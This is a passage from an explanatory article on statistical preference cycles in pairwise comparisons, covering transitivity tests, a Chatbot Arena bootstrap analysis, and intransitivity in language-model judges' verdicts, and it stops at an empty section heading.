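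Liu and colleagues show that the rate for a fixed panel also holds, up to logarithmic factors, for any Luce model with bounded weights. They find this surprising because it holds even if one response has a much larger weight than the rest. Suppose one response has weight 10 and 999 others have weight 1. The population prefers the first to any of the others with probability 10/11. A panel of three gets each such comparison wrong 2.3% of the time, so on average 23 of the 999 will beat the population's favourite. With 101 raters, this would almost never happen. The theorem again concerns small panels comparing a very large number of responses.

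Liu and colleagues also conjecture that, for a fixed panel, the probability that all the responses fall in a single cycle tends to 1 as n grows. They say they know of no earlier work on this, although C. E. Bell published a similar result for random voting in 1981.

### Random tournaments with unequal responses

When each pair of responses is compared once, separately from the other pairs, the results form what mathematicians call a tournament. How fast the number of cycles grows as responses are added depends on whether the new ones extend the range of quality or fall within the existing range.

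Pokharel and colleagues analyse the first case. They show that if Bradley–Terry scores are equally spaced, so that each added response extends the range, the expected number of cyclic triples grows only in proportion to n. Nearly all the cycles involve close neighbours, because a response almost never beats one of much higher quality. If raters prefer each response to the next by 75 to 25, each new response adds 0.31 cyclic triples on average, so 100 responses would have about 30 cyclic triples out of 161,700.

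If the weights stay within a fixed range, the number of cyclic triples grows like n³. When no weight is more than three times another, the minimum found earlier for single comparisons applies to every triple, so at least 3/16 of triples are cyclic on average. For 100 responses that is more than 30,000 cyclic triples, a thousand times as many as with equal spacing. Theorem 2.3 assumes a bounded range of this kind. Cycles become inevitable as the list grows because a longer list within a bounded range must contain more near ties.

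Chatterjee and Bhattacharya study a general version of the crowded case. They give each item a hidden quality drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and let the probability of winning depend in any way on the two items' qualities. A random triple has a positive probability of being cyclic unless there is a fixed order in which the higher item always wins. The argument with disjoint triples still applies, so the chance of avoiding all cycles falls at least exponentially with n.

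Their main result describes how much the number of cyclic triples varies around its average. There are three cases:

- If some items are expected to be in more cycles than others, the typical deviation is of order n^(5/2). Most of it comes from the luck of which items are drawn.
- If all items are expected to be in equally many cycles but the comparisons are not all coin tosses, it is of order n².
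- If every comparison is a fair coin toss, it is of order n^(3/2).

For 100 tied items, the average is 40,425 cyclic triples, with a standard deviation of about 175. If the better item instead wins each comparison with probability 0.75, the average falls to about 30,300 but the standard deviation rises to roughly 600. A margin of error calculated for pure guessing would therefore be far too small. In the n^(5/2) case, judging more pairs among the same items wouldn't remove the main source of variation, which is the choice of items.

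All these counts assume that every pair has been compared, which requires many comparisons when n is large. Pokharel and colleagues note that if each pair is compared with probability q, only a fraction q³ of the triples have all three pairs compared. With 100 responses and a tenth of the pairs compared, that leaves about 160 of the 161,700 triples. The share of cyclic triples among them is still an unbiased estimate of the overall share, provided the pairs were chosen without regard to the results. But finding no cyclic triple no longer rules out a cycle because, as Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan point out, when some pairs have no verdict, the data can contain longer cycles without any cyclic triple.

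## Telling a spurious cycle from a real one

Telling whether a cycle in the data is spurious requires estimating how many cycles would appear under the same conditions if the population had none, and then testing whether the data differ from that estimate by more than chance would explain.

### What a count of cycles leaves out

Suppose a team finds that 10% of its triples are cyclic. If raters judged each pair once and the preferences are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.599, as in the earlier worked example, sampling alone would make 24% of triples cyclic, so 10% is less than expected. With the same preferences and 101 comparisons per pair, sampling would make only 4% cyclic, so 10% would be more than expected. If five raters each ranked three tied responses, the expected rate would be 6.9%.

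The team therefore needs a null model, a population that has no cycle but otherwise resembles the real one. The model must match the number of comparisons on each pair, the margins, and the way the comparisons were collected. Margins are the easiest to get wrong, because tying all the responses does not produce the most cycles in a finite sample. In the earlier example where only the best and worst responses are nearly tied, the population has a definite order, yet up to 49% of panels of 25 raters show a cycle. Anyone who compared that rate with the 8.8% for tied responses would wrongly conclude that the population has a cycle.

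Even with the right null model, the number of cyclic triples is a poor measure of how far the data depart from an order. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes two sets of preferences over items numbered 0 to 101. In each set, the larger number wins every comparison except one, so reversing that one verdict would give a perfect order. The set in which item 0 beats item 2 has one cycle, while the set in which item 0 beats item 101 has 100, one for each item in between.

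Counting cyclic triples also ignores the size of each majority. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with two inconsistent triples built in. Each pair was compared ten times, and each comparison recorded how far one item beat the other. Counting cyclic triples detected the inconsistency in 7.8% of runs, barely above the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Thirty items form 4,060 triples, so accidental cycles easily hide a few real ones. A test that gave each item a score and added up the squared errors of the fit detected the inconsistency in 81.8% of runs.

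### Transitivity as the null hypothesis

The oldest formal approach is to assume that the population has no cycle and look for evidence against that assumption. The assumption is usually weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that if A has at least a 50% chance of beating B, and B has at least a 50% chance of beating C, then A has at least a 50% chance of beating C.

A likelihood-ratio test compares the highest probability that any population could give the observed votes with the highest probability that a population satisfying the null hypothesis could give them. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, so a large value means that the null hypothesis fits badly.

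With three responses, the statistic is zero if the sample has no cycle. If it has one, the best-fitting transitive population keeps the two stronger majorities and brings the weakest to the edge of a tie. When a share x of n comparisons supports the weakest majority, the statistic is

2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)].

Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. In 30 offers of each pair, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times each. Here x is 2/3 and n is 30, so the statistic is 3.40.

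The best-fitting population here lies on the boundary of the set that the null hypothesis allows. The standard chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom assumes that it lies in the interior, so it doesn't apply to this statistic. Suppose the weakest pair is really tied and the other two majorities are strong. Half of all samples will then put the lead on the side that makes no cycle, which gives a statistic of zero. The right distribution is therefore half zeros and half chi-square, which lowers the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 2.71 and makes the adviser's cycle significant. With more than three options, the correct mixture has more parts, and their weights depend on the geometry of the boundary.

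Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, developed a test of this kind and applied it to the best-known evidence of intransitive choice, Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment. Eight students chose between five gambles, seeing each of the ten pairs 20 times, and Tversky concluded that one person's majority choices could form a cycle. When Iverson and Falmagne used the correct distribution, only one of the violations of transitivity was significant. If all eight students had transitive majorities and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%, so a single significant result is weak evidence.

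According to Regenwetter and colleagues, more than 600 works cited Tversky's study over 20 years and fewer than 25 cited the correction. A later Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues favoured Tversky's conclusion over the other models considered. Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not include a model in which a person holds different consistent rankings at different times.

The test gives a significant result only if the weakest majority is convincing, so it rarely reports a false cycle but can miss a real one. If all three pairs are tied and the comparisons are separate, it gives a false alarm in only about one in 4,000 samples. But if the weakest majority in a real cycle is 51%, that pair needs about 21,000 comparisons for a 90% chance of reaching significance.

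Full rankings also cap the weakest of a cycle's three majorities at two thirds, so even the strongest possible cycle needs at least 30 raters to be significant at the 5% level by an exact binomial calculation. The cycle among Condorcet's sixty voters would not be significant, because its weakest majority is 33 to 27, and an evenly matched pair would give a particular side at least 33 votes about 26% of the time.

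The calculation for three responses also applies only to a triple chosen in advance. Five options form ten triples, each of which can cycle in two directions, so a researcher who tests only the most striking of the twenty possible cycles is more likely to be misled by chance than the calculation suggests. Regenwetter and colleagues found several studies that tested only one of the possible cycles, and they recommend testing all the constraints together.

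### Violation as the null hypothesis

If a test of transitivity finds no violation, the population may be transitive, or the sample may be too small to reveal one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes as its null hypothesis that transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting the null is positive evidence for an order.

The statistic measures how much the best-fitting intransitive population loses in fit compared with the sample shares. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 70% of the time, with n comparisons on each pair. The sample can reach the edge of a cycle in two ways:

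- Bring the preference for A over C down to a tie. By the formula above, this costs 0.165n.
- Bring both of the other preferences down to ties. This costs 0.081n.

The statistic is the smaller of the two values, 0.081n. When there are more than three responses, the test computes this value for every triple and takes the smallest. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 4.23, which takes about 53 comparisons per pair in this example. In the earlier worked example, it would take about 211, even if the sample shares matched the population exactly. With 101 comparisons per pair, 96% of samples from that population contain no cycle, but most of those samples don't provide enough evidence to establish an order by this test.

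The threshold of 4.23 is based on the intransitive population that is easiest to mistake for an orderly one, where A ties with B, B ties with C, and C always beats A. This population violates weak transitivity, but a small lead in either tied pair can make a sample look orderly. Each tied pair adds to the statistic only if one particular option leads in the sample. In large samples, neither pair adds to it a quarter of the time, one pair does half the time, and both do a quarter of the time. The threshold therefore comes from a mixture of chi-square distributions with zero, one and two degrees of freedom.

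Adding responses doesn't raise the threshold. Every triple has to pass to affirm an order, so extra triples add chances to detect a violation without adding ways to affirm one by luck. In a search for a cycle, by contrast, each extra triple adds a chance of a false alarm.

Exact ties cause difficulty for both tests. If all the responses are tied, weak transitivity holds, but an arbitrarily small change in the population's preferences could create a cycle, so no amount of data can reliably affirm an order. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring every margin to exceed a minimum set in advance. In Toyoda's simulations with two tied pairs, the earlier test's rate of wrongly affirming transitivity rose with sample size, well above the intended 5%, while the new test's rate stayed near 5%. The earlier test was usually more powerful when all margins were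 0.05, a case its assumptions covered, but with margins of 0.15 the new test reached high power with fewer comparisons.

With both tests, we can conclude that the data support a cycle, an order, or neither. The verdicts of 8 to 5, 11 to 2 and 7 to 6 in the earlier example support neither. The sample has a cycle, so Toyoda's test can't support an order, but the statistic against transitivity is only 0.08, which is too small to support a cycle.

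The new test requires the same number of independent comparisons for every pair, so it doesn't cover full rankings or platforms where some pairs get most of the votes. An affirmed order doesn't mean the Bradley–Terry model fits, because weak transitivity restricts only whether each preference probability is above or below one half.

### Regenerating the votes

A parametric bootstrap can handle uneven data. It fits a model that has no cycles, simulates votes from it, and checks whether the real votes look unusual compared with the simulated ones. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applied this method to Chatbot Arena in July.

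The analysis uses log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that one response wins to the probability that it loses. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds for a pair are the difference between the two responses' scores. They add up to zero around any loop because each score is added once and subtracted once. In Condorcet's example, each response is preferred to the next with probability 2/3, so the log odds are 0.69 for each pair. These add up to 2.08 instead of zero, so no scores can reproduce them.

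For a larger set of pairs, least squares finds the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The remainder is the cyclic part. Its share is its squared size divided by the squared size of all the log odds, with the same weights.

Xing started with 57,477 comparisons among 64 language models. Dropping ties, which made up 31% of the data, and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left a connected group of 32 models and 74 pairs, with 15,001 decisive votes. The test then had three steps:

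1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.
2. Draw new votes from the fitted model, giving each pair as many as it had in the data, and repeat this 2,000 times.
3. Compute the cyclic share of each artificial dataset and compare it with the observed share.

The observed cyclic share was 4.2%. The artificial datasets averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. Only 0.8% reached 4.2%, so sampling noise under Bradley–Terry is an unlikely explanation. A likelihood-ratio test of the same model gave almost the same result (p = 0.007).

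The departure from Bradley–Terry is nevertheless small. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and Xing estimates that 0.0013 bits remain after subtracting the loss expected from noise. Predicting a 50% preference as 52% would lose about the same amount. Each pair had about 200 votes, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could detect the misfit only by combining many pairs.

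Some of the analyst's choices affect the result. It remained significant when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06, and it lost significance when Xing also included pairs with few votes. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where the cyclic share was 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but this was not significant by itself (p = 0.088). The simulated votes are also independent, so if the same visitors voted repeatedly, the real noise would be larger than the simulated noise and the p-values would be too small.

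The test detects a failure of the Bradley–Terry model, which can occur without a majority cycle. In one of Xing's examples, the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. The corresponding preferences are 60%, 60% and 88%, so majorities rank the responses A, B, C. Yet the cyclic share is 31%, more than seven times the share in Chatbot Arena, and the best-fitting scores put B above A. For three responses compared equally often, a majority cycle requires a cyclic share above one third. But in a set of 32 models, a cycle among three close ones could add almost nothing to the cyclic share, because the large differences between other models dominate the total. The Arena result therefore neither shows that a majority cycle exists nor rules one out.

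The artificial votes have to cover the same pairs as the real ones, because different choices of pairs can lead to different scores when the population has a cyclic part. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove this for the rating system used in chess in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*. In Condorcet's example, A comes out on top if we compare only A with B and B with C, but B does if we compare only B with C and C with A.

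If the comparisons contain no loops, some set of scores fits the estimated preferences perfectly, so no analysis of the scores' errors can find an inconsistency. Singh and Davidov show that their tests have no power unless the data include an inconsistent triple with all three pairs compared. Very uneven sampling can also hide an inconsistency. In one of their simulations, the test detected the inconsistency 10.7% of the time using all the pairs and 67.8% using only the well-sampled ones.

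Singh and Davidov also analysed nine seasons of American professional basketball, and in every season the results were inconsistent with a single score per team. To identify the teams responsible, they returned to counting cycles, treating an even record between two teams as a win for either. They identified 12 of the 30 teams in 2023–24 this way. Because this rule can count three teams with even records against one another as a cycle, it provides much weaker evidence than the test.

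### Random rankings as a benchmark

Many datasets have too few raters per prompt to test whether any particular cycle is real. Researchers can still test whether cycles are more or less common across many prompts than they would be if raters ranked at random.

In the *TASTE* dataset of May 2026, four image generators each produced a design for the same prompt, and five professional designers ranked the results. One group of five judged aesthetics on five criteria, and another group judged how well the designs matched a description on four. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. The designers compared two images at a time, but the dataset stores each person's choices as a ranking, so the released data contain no cycles within one designer's choices. The observed cycle rate should therefore be compared with the rate expected from five full rankings of four equally good responses, rather than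 the 62.5% expected from separate comparisons.

Each prompt has four triples, each cyclic with probability 5/72, so the average number of cyclic triples per prompt is 0.278. Some prompts have two, so the share of prompts with at least one is lower than 0.278. In the researchers' simulation it was 0.211, or about 17 prompts out of 80.

| Group and criterion | Prompts with a cycle, out of 80 | Rate | p-value against 0.211 |
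|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | not significant |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 10 | 12.5% | not significant |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 7 | 8.8% | 0.006 |
| Aesthetics: colour harmony | 11 | 13.8% | not significant |
| Aesthetics: typography | 6 | 7.5% | 0.001 |
| Description: overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | not significant |
| Description: colour accuracy | 9 | 11.3% | 0.028 |
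| Description: spatial accuracy | 12 | 15.0% | not significant |
| Description: typography | 5 | 6.3% | 0.0005 |

Of the four significantly low rates, only the two for typography remain significant after a strict correction for running nine tests. But all nine rates are below the benchmark, and together they come to 84 cycles in 720 prompts, or 11.7%. Random rankings would give about 152 cycles, so the designers were clearly not ranking at random.

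Simpler statistics detect agreement among the designers better than the cycle rate does. The five designers split 3 to 2 on only 46.6% of pairs, compared with 62.5% under random ranking. On every criterion, a test of such splits or of the correlation between designers' rankings rejected randomness with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

The researchers also drew random groups of five people and four items from older datasets. Cycles appeared in 10.7% of the groups for sushi, 14.6% for films and 6.0% for pictures from the four best AI image generators in one dataset.

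*TASTE* also concludes that the low cycle rates rule out factions, meaning groups of designers with consistent but conflicting tastes. They don't, because factions don't always raise the cycle rate. As in the earlier example of a population split between two opposite rankings, an odd panel can never produce a cycle if there are only two factions. The positive correlation between designers, which averaged between 0.10 and 0.22 depending on the criterion, doesn't rule out factions either. If 70% of raters held one ranking and 30% its exact reverse, the correlation would average 0.16 and there would be no cycles.

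An average rate also can't show which cycles are real. If a few prompts have real cycles and many others are clear-cut, the average could still be well below 21.1%. A single cycle among five rankings isn't convincing either, because at least one of its majorities must be 3 to 2.

### Cycles that more data confirm

Some cycles persist however many comparisons one collects. The adviser in the student's story taught in a different building on each of three days and always chose the nearest meeting place. The adviser's ranking was consistent each day, but the three rankings were those of Condorcet's paradox, so the majority choices across the three days formed a cycle. A likelihood-ratio test correctly rejects transitivity for these majority choices, but that doesn't show that the adviser was inconsistent on any day.

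Groups of raters can produce the same pattern. If a third of a population holds each of Condorcet's rankings, 37% of panels of five show a cycle, and 99.9% of panels of 101 do. For tied responses, the rate rises only from 6.9% to 8.7% over the same panel sizes. A fresh panel of 101 also almost always repeats a real cycle of this strength in the same direction, but does so only 4.3% of the time if the responses are tied. The population with one near tie can also produce the same cycle in almost half of its panels, so repetition doesn't prove that a cycle is real. A larger panel distinguishes the two cases by showing whether the weakest majority persists.

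A single rater can produce a cycle by judging on several criteria. Suppose a rater compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers the one that wins on at least two. If the answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on brevity, the rater will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) shows that a majority vote over three attributes can produce cycles of any strength and length, even though each attribute alone gives a consistent order.

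The sum P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) can help separate these explanations. It is at most 2 if every choice follows a consistent ranking, even if the ranking differs between people or from day to day. The rater with three criteria has a sum of 3, and the adviser has a sum of exactly 2. Another adviser in the same story picks A over B and B over C each 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These majorities form a consistent order, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit for any mixture of rankings.

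Regenwetter and colleagues used this limit to reanalyse 107 datasets in which different people had made the choices. Twelve exceeded the limit, but only four did so significantly, about as many as a 5% false-positive rate would produce. Some of the studies let participants change earlier answers, so the answers may not have been independent. The result suggests that most of these people could have been choosing from consistent rankings. It doesn't rule out majority cycles in the groups, because Condorcet's population has one and would pass the same test.

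Pooling different people can also distort preferences without creating a majority cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people each judged all 136 pairs of 17 snacks. With the group treated as a single chooser, 41.8% of the 680 triples violated strong stochastic transitivity. This condition is stricter than the absence of a cycle, because it requires the preference for the best item over the worst to be at least as strong as each of the other two preferences in the triple. For example, people preferred KitKat to fruit snacks 61.3% of the time, but the condition required at least 83.9%. The majority still favoured KitKat, so this was not a cycle. The 41.8% is also not adjusted for chance, which would produce violations in about three quarters of triples if the items were tied and the comparisons were separate.

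The strongest evidence that cyclic structure can be widespread comes from games, where one strategy can counter another. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) studied professional matches of the strategy game StarCraft II and found that, in the model that best predicted the results, more than 70% of triples of players violated a strict form of transitivity. Human raters have no such reason to produce cycles, and there is much less evidence of cycles in their majority preferences.

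*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports intransitivity that sampling noise can't explain. Treating every cycle as noise can therefore discard valid preferences. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which filters out cycles in language-model judges' verdicts as probable errors, acknowledges this risk when responses excel on different criteria. Its suggested remedies include consulting several judges and checking whether the same cyclic pattern recurs across samples.

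## Cycles in the verdicts of language-model judges

Many developers now use a language model instead of people to compare responses. The prompt usually contains a question and two answers, and the model picks the better answer. This costs much less than hiring raters, and developers can repeat the same comparison as often as they like.

For a model judge, P(A, B) is the probability that the model picks A over B. Repeating the query gives a better estimate of that probability, much as adding raters gives a better estimate of a population's preference. But the repeated answers all come from the same model, not from the population the developer cares about. The model's tendencies may also form a cycle, which more queries would not remove.

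A model's temperature setting controls how much its output varies. At temperature zero, a model normally answers the same prompt the same way every time, so repeating the comparisons adds no information and does not remove any cycle in the verdicts.

### Which biases produce cycles

Some models favour whichever answer comes first in the prompt. An extreme judge would always pick the first one. If the developer shows each pair in a random order, this judge's verdicts amount to coin tosses, and a quarter of triples will be cyclic. Repeating the queries in the same order removes none of these cycles. But if the prompts always follow a list, with A before B and B before C, the judge's verdicts reproduce the list and never form a cycle.

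Showing each pair in both orders usually prevents cycles caused by position bias. Suppose A's Bradley–Terry score exceeds B's by g, and being shown first adds b to either response's score. The log odds that the judge prefers A are then g + b when A comes first and g − b when it comes second. The average of A's two win probabilities is above one half exactly when g is positive, so the averaged preferences follow the scores and cannot cycle.

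A bias towards long answers raises the score of every long answer, which can make the ranking badly wrong without creating any cycles. A cycle can survive averaging over both positions only if how the judge compares answers changes from pair to pair, as with the earlier rater who judged on three criteria.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured position bias in six models. The models compared the readability of school texts and the quality of student essays, seeing each pair in both orders. Gemma 3 4B, which ran without randomness, kept only 22% of its readability verdicts when the order was swapped, and every verdict that changed had favoured the text shown first. The direction of the bias can depend on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict, it had favoured the text shown first in 97% of cases for readability but only 3% for essays.

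### Measured rates without ties

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. Each model judged every pair three times on each of four criteria, for a total of 40,320 queries. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so there were no ties. Depending on the model and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, and between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle. Coin tosses would make 25% of triples cyclic and produce a cycle in more than 99.9% of articles.

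Gupta and Kumar argue that the low rate per triple hides how many articles are affected. Much of the difference arises because the eight summaries of each article form 56 triples. If 0.8% of triples were cyclic and the cycles were scattered at random, 36% of articles would contain at least one. When Llama 3.1 70B judged coherence, 33% of articles actually contained one.

Mistral Small's cycles clustered in some articles. If cyclic triples were scattered at random at the model's 4.1% rate for coherence, 90% of articles would have at least one, but only 50% did. A single article had 17, about a quarter of the model's total for that criterion. Eight summaries can have at most 20 cyclic triples, and coin tosses would produce 14 on average, so the verdicts on that article were no more consistent than random guesses.

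The study does not describe swapping the order of the summaries. If the prompts always listed them in the same order, position bias would have made the verdicts look more consistent than they were.

Pokharel and colleagues found similar rates in June 2026 when three small models ranked people for scarce help. The models judged which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients needed care more urgently, for about 40% of the pairs in groups of 325 to 698 people. The reported coefficients of consistency, between 0.79 and 0.93, correspond to cycles in 1.8% to 5.2% of triples.

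The rate of cyclic triples stayed about the same in smaller, randomly drawn subsets of each group. This is expected whatever produced the verdicts, because a random subset has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the whole group. Pokharel and colleagues instead take it as evidence that the models' errors don't depend on how far apart two people are, since with equally spaced Bradley–Terry scores the rate falls as the group grows.

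In the data on homeless families, Qwen had the highest share of cyclic triples of the three models, but its rankings from two separate samples of pairs agreed best. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.93 for Qwen and 0.88 for each of the others. If all cycles came from random error, the judge with the most cycles should give the least stable rankings. Qwen may therefore repeat some of its cycles, but the study compared only the rankings, not the individual cycles. On the emergency data, the three models were almost equally stable.

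### Why the treatment of ties matters

Brocai and Becker record a tie whenever swapping the texts changes the verdict. A cycle then requires three pairs whose verdicts all stay the same after the swap, and none of the six models produced one on either set of texts. This is limited evidence of consistency, because even tossing a coin for every query would make only 3.1% of triples cyclic under this rule. The published percentages also imply only about 240 triples per model and set of texts, and a judge with a true cycle rate of 0.5% would produce no cycles in a sample that size about 30% of the time.

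They also count violations that involve ties. In the most common kind, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. With these included, 3.6% to 29.3% of triples violate transitivity. Such a triple need not be a mistake, as Brocai and Becker also point out. A may be slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, with only the difference between A and C large enough for the judge to detect. The judge that always picks the first text would have no violations under this rule, since it would tie every pair.

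*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for changed verdicts but counts sets of responses instead of triples. Depending on the model, 7% to 32% of sets of four responses contained a violation, as did 15% to 55% of sets of five. The paper's "circular" violations include triples where A beats B, B beats C, and A only ties with C, so even that category includes more than Condorcet cycles.

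The proposed remedy adds up the model's probabilities from both orders instead of recording a tie. Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. Its most likely answer changes with the order, so the usual rule records a tie, but the totals are 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so A wins. Summing reduced the share of sets with a violation to 2–8% for four responses and 4–18% for five. Agreement with the reference verdicts also rose, by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because ties counted as errors, so even breaking them at random would have raised the score.

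*Voting with the Graph* lets the judge answer "tie" and records no verdict for those pairs. It reports that 5% to 9% of sets of four responses contain a cycle. For one judge, a prompt that encouraged ties cut the rate from 6.7% to 2.3%, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%. A judge can therefore have a low cycle rate because it answers "tie" on difficult comparisons.

| Study | Treatment of ties | What the rate counts | Judges | Coin tosses |
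|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | No ties allowed | Cyclic triples | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | No ties allowed | Sets of eight with a cycle | 33–67% | over 99.9% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Judge may answer "tie" | Cyclic triples | 1.8–5.2% | 25% |
| *Voting with the Graph* | Judge may answer "tie" | Sets of four with a cycle | 5–9% | 62.5% |
| Brocai and Becker | Changed verdict is a tie | Cyclic triples | 0.0% | 3.1% |
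| Brocai and Becker | Changed verdict is a tie | Triples with any violation | 3.6–29.3% | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues | Changed verdict is a tie | Sets of four with any violation | 7–32% | 94% |

(The last column assumes a judge that never answers "tie" and tosses a new coin for every query.)

The strict cycle rates are closer to each other when all are expressed per triple. A set of four with a cycle normally has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so 5–9% of sets corresponds to roughly 1–5% of triples. This is close to the rates for summaries and for people in need of help, and far below the 25% for coin tosses.

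### Close pairs

Most of the inconsistency comes from pairs of similar quality. Brocai and Becker used human ratings to measure how far apart two texts were. On the readability task, when the two texts were swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept 66% of its verdicts on the closest quarter of pairs and 96% on the most distant quarter. All six models showed the same pattern on both tasks.

Random error and a fixed bias would both make a judge's verdicts inconsistent mainly on close pairs, so this pattern doesn't show that the inconsistency is random. A small preference for the first position, for example, can change the verdict only when the texts are nearly equal. The four open-weight models in the study ran without randomness, so every change in their verdicts came from swapping the order of the texts.

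Errors on close pairs also have little effect on a ranking. Despite its extreme position bias, Gemma 3 4B produced a readability ranking that correlated 0.68 with the human one, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts. Across the twelve combinations of model and task, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. The share of transitivity violations had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With only twelve points, the test could easily have missed a moderately strong relationship.

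### Removing cycles as noise

*Voting with the Graph*, from October 2025, proposes to delete the verdicts that cause cycles. The method first puts the responses in order:

1. A response that no other response beats goes to the front.
2. A response that beats no other goes to the back.
3. If there is neither, the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses goes next.

It repeats these steps until every response has a place in an order, then discards the verdicts that contradict that order. Each response's score is its wins minus its losses in the remaining verdicts.

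This can identify an error when there are at least four responses. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge's only wrong verdict is preferring D to A. That verdict belongs to two cyclic triples, while every other verdict belongs to at most one. A and B have the same surplus of wins. If the method puts A first, it discards only the wrong verdict.

A single cycle of three gives no such clue. If A beats B, C and D, and B, C and D form a cycle, those three each have one win and two losses. The method then puts them in an arbitrary order, whereas counting wins would leave them tied. This case may be common in the benchmark behind the 5–9% figure, where each set has one good answer and three worse ones.

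The case for the method depends on the responses having a true order and on cycles coming mainly from random error. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, where each verdict was right with probability 0.70 to 0.90, 85% of the discarded verdicts were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But every simulated set had a true order, so the simulations can't show whether cycles in real judges' verdicts come mainly from random error.

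The reported cycle rate suggests that random error accounts for only a small part of the judges' mistakes. With four responses in a true order, a single error creates a cycle only if it falls on one of the three pairs that are not neighbours. If every verdict has the same small chance of a random error, the cycle rate is about three times that chance, so a cycle rate of 5–9% implies random errors in only 2–3% of verdicts. But the judge with a cycle rate of 6.7% gave the wrong verdict about 14% of the time. On these assumptions, most of its mistakes were systematic, and deleting cycles would not correct them. The share of random errors could be higher if they fall mostly on neighbouring responses, where they create fewer cycles.

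Gupta and Kumar tried a related repair, finding the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Compared with counting wins, it changed agreement with human rankings by at most one of the 28 pairs of summarisation systems, improving agreement with one judge and reducing it with another. They conclude that the cycles are "sparse noise", although they also describe the clustering of cycles in a few articles as "not random noise". The repair's small effect is not evidence for either description, because with so few cycles it would change little in either case.

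### Several orderings within one model

A September 2026 study, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, proposes instead that a model may contain several consistent orderings and draw on different ones for different queries. Its verdicts can then cycle for the same reason a group's can.

Two orderings are enough. Suppose that in 60% of queries a model follows Bradley–Terry weights of 9 for A, 3 for C and 1 for B, and that in the other 40% it always ranks B above C above A. Its overall preferences are:

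- A over B: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54
- B over C: 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55
- C over A: 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55

These form a cycle, although each ordering is consistent. More queries would confirm the cycle, and a method that deletes cycles as noise would discard an accurate record of the model's preferences.

Seven open-weight models compared every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four prompts, with repeated samples. In one dilemma, about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

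Violations of strong stochastic transitivity were more common than a single noisy ordering would predict, even with the prompt and the order held fixed. Such violations need not be cycles, so the result doesn't show how many majority cycles there were. The predicted rate relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together. With so many samples, even a slight misfit becomes statistically significant. The excess over the predicted rate ranged from a negligible 0.02 percentage points to about 9.

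The researchers then fitted a model that allows up to five orderings. It usually predicted comparisons on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the isotopes. The effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one ordering but the excess violations remained, so multiple orderings can't explain the violations in those cases.

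The orderings need not represent different values, either. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about a fact. The study notes that correlated errors across comparisons could also look like several orderings. Its findings may not carry over to answers written for the same prompt, because the items it compared were jokes, people, cities and isotopes.

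### How to separate the two explanations

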